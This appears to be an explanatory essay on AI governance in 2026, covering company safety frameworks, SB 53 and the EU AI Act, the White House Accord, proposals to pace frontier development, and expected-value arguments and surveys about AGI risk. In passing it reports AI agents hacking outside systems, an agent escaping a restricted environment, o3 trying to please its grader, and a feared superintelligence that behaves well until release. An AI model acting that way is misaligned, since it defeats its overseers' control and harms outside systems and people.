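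China is only months behind the United States in its best AI models but much further behind in making chips, so whether the two countries are near-equals depends on the measure. The United States would give up more in a halt because it is ahead, which may be one reason Xi is keener on cooperation than Trump. The argument also assumes that the leading country will be able to control what it builds, since otherwise being ahead would only mean reaching the danger first.

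MIRI expects governments to adopt its agreement in stages. It imagines the United States and China first promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and other vital systems, then opening secure lines between senior officials and warning each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could become one of those early steps, but it would be a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors approve training runs in Texas.

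## Regulating and slowing AI while it is being built

The leading AI companies don't want a halt. They tell critics that development can continue if rules and safeguards keep up with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. For now, the companies make most of those choices themselves.

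### How a company safety framework works

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers have published safety frameworks. Each company names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and promises to test every new model and have certain safeguards in place if it crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, rates a model's biological capability "high" if the model could give people with only basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. If the rating is "critical", it needs safeguards during development too.

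Testers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company may have to act before it is sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, so it added filters for dangerous questions and tighter security for the weights. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about hacking (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

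But the company writes the rules and can change them, and it also runs the tests and judges the results. In its original framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone wouldn't help if its rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A company in a race has obvious reasons to want this freedom, but its safeguards may then weaken just when competition is fiercest.

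A company can also have a good framework and still ignore its own staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Until recently, the main penalty for breaking a safety promise was bad publicity.

### The laws in force in late 2026

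California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned these promises into legal duties. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Companies can still change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

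The fine is tiny for companies of this size. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, two million times the maximum fine for one violation. The duty to publish probably matters more, because employees, journalists and courts can hold the company to what it publishes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. They help outsiders see what a company is doing, but don't require the company to get a regulator's approval before it trains or releases a model.

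The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a model off the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It offers less protection against models that companies keep for their own research, and critics expect the most dangerous systems to appear first among these.

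China's main chatbot rules, from 2023, have the same gap. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering many kinds of AI service to the public, but the rules exempt AI that the public can't use. Much of the assessment concerns political content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI's risks more closely but doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

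Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He wants the United States to regulate frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block models that failed. He says the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aircraft, which would call for stricter rules, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet. The critics would say that waiting is a mistake, since Amodei himself expects AI to move much faster than Congress.

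### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is about today's frontier models as well as future ones. Its name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

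Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor checks the controls as well.
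- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Banks and other large companies commonly organise their controls this way, and it could catch some failures like those of 2026. OpenAI's board, for example, might have heard about the ignored warnings earlier. But the accord created no legal requirements, so a company could ignore it without being fined. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

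### The calls to slow down

By then several company heads had said that the industry was moving too fast. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the industry. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

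Four days later, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

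He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check its safety work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

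Amodei saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good answer to people who say that a delay only postpones the problem, but only if a year or two is enough.

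Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres and doubts that companies with so much money at stake will hold back unless they are sure their competitors will too. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted environment.

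### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its weights first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

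It would do much less to postpone the danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the next AI model can start from better methods. Lifland thinks the forecasting model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week delay.

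Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long each waiting period would delay two milestones if companies kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
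|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The waiting period achieves more because it repeats with each new model and slows the feedback from one model to the next. But even the longer version falls well short of the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He would pause AI research now, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the negotiations failed.

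### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. They write that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

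OpenAI does suggest a way to measure capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so companies should compare how well their models do this. Suppose a text has $N$ fragments and the model gives probability $p_i$ to the fragment that actually comes next at position $i$. Its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

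A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreed limit would be a perplexity that no company's model could go below until the company had the required safeguards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores even though they help its competitors.

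Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of pacing would have to make up for its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He stresses that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company held to a perplexity limit might therefore put more effort into that stage, which could be harmful in itself, since reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 increasingly try to please its grader.

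Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying text predictors had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods. Perplexity might still be useful alongside other measures, but a company could stay within the limit and build something dangerous.

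### Why a company loses by slowing down alone

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules are needed to keep careful companies from falling behind. Suppose, for example, that two companies compete for profits of 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If one races while the other paces itself, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. Racing also leads to accidents that cause an expected 40 units of harm, of which the racer bears only 10 and the public bears the rest.

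| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 20, B gets 70 |
| **A races** | A gets 70, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Whatever B does, A gets 20 more by racing than by pacing itself, and the same is true of B. So even if neither company is reckless or greedy, both race and get 40 each, although both would prefer the 50 each they would get by pacing themselves.

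Liability can change the outcome. If a racing company had to pay for all 40 units of harm, racing alone would leave it with 40 instead of 50, and racing against another racer would leave it with 10 instead of 20. Pacing would then be better whether or not the other company raced. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't excuse them. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability alone isn't enough. For example, it can't make a company pay more than it owns.

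A law could instead fine companies for racing. In the example, the expected fine has to be more than 20. If the authorities catch only one offender in ten, the fine itself has to exceed 200, twice the profits of the whole market. If auditors inside the companies raise the chance of detection to 80%, a fine of just over 25 is enough. This is the best argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who don't change the payoffs much without a penalty but make a moderate one enough to deter racing.

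Companies might also keep to shared limits without a law if they compete for many rounds. Suppose two companies each promise to pace themselves until one catches the other racing. A company that cheats gains 20 in the first round, but then both race and it loses 10 in every later round, so it ends up worse off if there are more than two later rounds. But AGI might end the competition. A company that expects to win everything in the next round has no later losses to worry about, so a voluntary agreement is weakest when AGI seems close, which is also the most dangerous time.

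American companies also can't freely agree to slow down together, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A pact between American companies would also leave out Chinese ones, which he estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. That lead gives the Americans some time to work on safety, but far less than the many years Lifland wants.

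### Whether pacing excuses the race or protects the leaders

Some critics think these proposals make a reckless race look responsible. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier by describing a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards he considers "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei thinks this works less well, but it would have to work much less well to justify speeding up the field.

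Other critics think the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's September essay argued for ending open-source AI and would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". This criticism has some merit. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, which would affect open-weight developers most because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it. Testing and auditing also cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one.

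But the charge of entrenchment fits some proposals much better than others. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and a shared limit on capability would hurt the leaders most. If the best company had to stop at the limit, a company four months behind could catch up in four months. Liability for accidents also costs the leaders more if they have more customers and more powerful models. The danger is greatest where the leading companies help write the standards and choose who checks compliance, and the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards for the industry.

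## Weighing the risk of building against the cost of not building

Nobody can yet prove that an AGI would be safe or that it would be fatal. Building one is therefore a gamble, and people can only judge whether it is worth taking by comparing it with the alternatives, which also carry risks.

### The break-even probability

Call the probability of catastrophe $p$. Let $G$ be the gain if AGI goes well and $L$ the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with not building it. The expected gain, $(1-p)G$, is larger than the expected loss, $pL$, only if

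$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the loss would be as large as the gain, building is worth it when the probability of the loss, $p$, is below 50%. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, $p$ has to be below 1%. Two people who both put $p$ at 10% can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The size of the loss compared with the gain depends mostly on whose interests they count.

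### People alive now and people not yet born

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. People would then gain 1,360 years if it succeeded and lose 40 if it failed, so building is worth it if $p$, the probability of failure, is below 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

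Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky heart surgery, because everyone alive today will die if it isn't built. About 170,000 people die every day.

The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, and he also tries versions in which extra years count for less. A worse problem comes from his note that $p$ could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. The same arithmetic would then justify killing 97% of the population to give 1,400 years each to the other 3%, since that slightly raises the average. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters, even to someone who ignores future generations.

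The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should be more willing than most people to risk building AGI. Bostrom says that his paper doesn't imply any particular policy, and that he left the question of future generations for later work.

Including future generations can change the answer completely. Suppose a long human future is worth 99 points without AGI and 100 with it, while extinction is worth nothing. The gain is 1 and the loss is 99, so building is worth it only if the probability of extinction, $p$, is below 1%. As Bostrom notes, his 2003 work showed that even a very long delay can be right on this view if it makes extinction less likely. A 50-year delay matters a great deal to people alive now but hardly at all to a civilisation that might last a million years.

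Concern for future generations can also favour building AGI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out without AGI, and a successful AGI would remove that danger, building it would improve the odds of survival as long as $p$, the chance that AGI itself would cause extinction, was below 20%.

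### Economic growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for getting richer. Judging by what people in the United States will pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life there is worth about $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) gives an example in which AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing them all. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 1% of six years' consumption, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, and the gain is 0.10, so the risk is worth taking.

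As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to what they consume. They should stop using the AI when this ratio reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 0.12 from the start, more than the gain of 0.1, and they should never use it.

How long the ratio takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the satisfaction people get from extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should continue for 40 years. They would run a one in three risk of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. If satisfaction levels off faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

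Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for different benefits. The curvature in the table measures how quickly satisfaction levels off as consumption rises. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

| Curvature | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
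| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because the satisfaction it can bring is limited. Longer life justifies much more risk, because extinction would take away the same thing, years of life. The case for taking the risk therefore depends mainly on medical benefits. If narrower AI could provide most of them, there would be much less reason to risk building AGI.

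In Jones's analysis, if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as future generations count for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. This compares building AI now with never building it. If a later generation could build it more safely, most of those future people would live longer anyway, and there would be far less reason to accept such a risk today.

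### When waiting pays

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in $p$ outweighs the yearly loss from delay. In Bostrom's model, that loss comes from people dying before AGI arrives, at a rate of 2.5% a year. Suppose $p$ starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth of its current value each year. The first year of waiting lowers $p$ by five percentage points. The deaths that year offset a little over one of those points, because the people who die lose only a 50% chance of a very long life. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about nine years, when $p$ has fallen to 19%.

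The table gives the best delay in this model for other starting risks and rates of progress.

| Yearly reduction in $p$ | $p$ starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

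The longest delays make sense when research progresses at a moderate pace. There is little point in waiting if it achieves almost nothing, and little need to wait long if it works quickly.

These delays are short because the model counts only people alive now. For someone who cares only about the survival of humanity, the danger of waiting is that something else wipes everyone out first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and $p$ again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of nine, and $p$ should be below 1% before anyone launches.

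Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system, so he recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. He would also base the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance.

This advice assumes that an AGI is harmless until somebody decides to release it. The critics think a superintelligence might escape from the laboratory or behave well until its release, in which case building it quickly would be the dangerous part.

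### What delay costs

Disease and ageing kill most of the roughly 62 million people who die each year. But only the deaths that AGI would have prevented count against delaying it, and doctors would still have today's AI and ordinary medical research in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing developed without AGI could justify a much longer wait.

Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misuse of existing AI. A safe superintelligence might help governments avoid these disasters. But the race to build one could make war more likely, so going faster might not reduce the danger even in the period before AGI arrives.

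The decision also depends on less careful rivals. The Straits Times reports Amodei's argument that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Suppose a careful company's project has a 10% chance of catastrophe and a rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful company holds back and there is an even chance that the rival then builds AGI, the risk is 15%. Holding back is safer only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is less than one in three. This gives the careful company a reason to seek an agreement with its rival, if one is feasible.

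Bostrom lists several ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Work might move into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Enforcement might require a worldwide system of control that later turns totalitarian, or a temporary pause might become permanent. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but several of them, such as secret military work, could also result from an unrestrained race.

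### What experts think the probability is

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Among other questions, they asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this one gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some gave very high estimates.

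A newer survey, from May and June 2026, asked AI experts to estimate the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if it progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the rapid scenario, the experts put the risk of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 15%.

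MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sounds more alarming, but it sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. According to the University of Queensland (2026), that could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 1/800 of the death toll in the Forecasting Research Institute's question.

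Prominent people often give higher figures than the typical researcher. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio, who estimates a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei, who estimates a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

These estimates differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. The 2023 question had no deadline and included permanent loss of power without mass death, whereas the 2026 survey counted only deaths. The answers also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who already worry about extinction are probably more likely to attend such an event.

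Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think attention to speculative disasters distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. That may be a reason to spend less time on such surveys, but it doesn't show that the survey's risk estimates are too high.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

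### Building an estimate from ways to survive

People can do better than name a number by instinct. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, break the risk into parts. Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped devise the puzzle about the rock climber, and here they and Goldstein describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
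- People ban research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. An optimist who gives each a 10% chance of failing would put the probability of destruction at one in 10,000.

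Cappelen and colleagues think this optimist is overconfident, because each way of surviving faces a serious difficulty. AI is improving quickly, a ban would have to last for thousands of years, powerful AI might compete with people for resources, and even small failures of oversight add up over time. They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gave the first two ways a combined 80% chance of saving humanity could put the risk at 5% or less only by giving the last two at least a 75% chance of saving it if the first two failed.

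Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as "destruction", and they consider a period of a few thousand years, so their results can't be compared directly with a forecast of extinction this century. The long period is also part of their reply to critics who doubt that powerful AI would end up in a destructive conflict with people. They say that people may be unable to deter an AI vastly more powerful than themselves, and that there would be thousands of years for something to go wrong.

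The estimate also depends on how someone divides the problem. If the last two ways of surviving counted as one, with a 50% chance of failing, the estimate would double from 6% to 12.5%. The failures may also share a cause. If there were an even chance of a fierce race, in which each way of surviving fails 90% of the time, or a calm world, in which each fails 10% of the time, each would fail half the time overall. But all four would fail about 33% of the time, five times the 6% found by multiplying the four 50% chances together. The method's main use is to show which assumptions produce a high or low estimate.

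### If the numbers are only guesses

These probabilities can reasonably be called guesses, since there are no past superintelligences to check them against. But anyone deciding whether to build relies on such a guess, even if they never write it down. Rough numbers can be enough to decide. Someone with a break-even point of 1% would decide against building now whether the risk was 5% or 50%, and someone with Bostrom's limit of 97% would prefer building now to never building in either case. Most of the survey answers lie between those two limits, so disagreements about values may matter more than disagreements about $p$.

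Uncertainty can be a reason to wait if a mistake is irreversible. Suppose the gain and the loss are both 100, and $p$ is equally likely to be 2% or 80%. The average is 41%, which is below the break-even point of 50%, and building at once has an expected value of 18. If people first found out which probability was right, they could build only in the safer case, and the expected value would be 48. Waiting for the answer is therefore better if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 30. Jones cites a similar finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if some of its harm is irreversible.

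This kind of precaution is easier to defend than Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety, which no option can meet. A precautionary government could instead put the burden of proof on developers. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes a version in which decision-makers start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then consider what could save it. Waiting makes sense only if people use the time to learn something and can still change their minds afterwards.

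### Consent to the gamble

It may be wrong to force a gamble on people who haven't agreed to it, even if the odds are good. Bostrom's heart patient chooses to have the operation, but a company that builds a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including those who had refused it. This is part of what Coxon meant when he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict. Airlines fly over houses without asking the residents, and a single objector can't ground the planes. But governments limit how dangerous the planes may be, and airlines have to pay for the damage if one crashes. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, and most of the people an American AI company puts at risk can't vote in American elections.

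A ban also imposes a risk on people without their consent. Someone with two years to live, who could live 40 more if AGI led to a cure, would live longer on average if AGI were built, provided the chance of catastrophe was below 95%. A healthy young person with 60 years left, who expected AGI to add 20, should oppose building it if the chance was above 25%. Bostrom concludes that old, ill or poor people should generally want AGI sooner than comfortable and secure people, although he adds that many of them also care about their grandchildren.

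Since no policy can satisfy everyone, somebody needs the authority to choose. AI companies have a weak claim to it, because they would keep much of the profit while everyone shared the danger. Elected governments have a better claim, but only on behalf of their own citizens. They could also approve a gamble that was good for today's voters and terrible for future generations, who can't vote.
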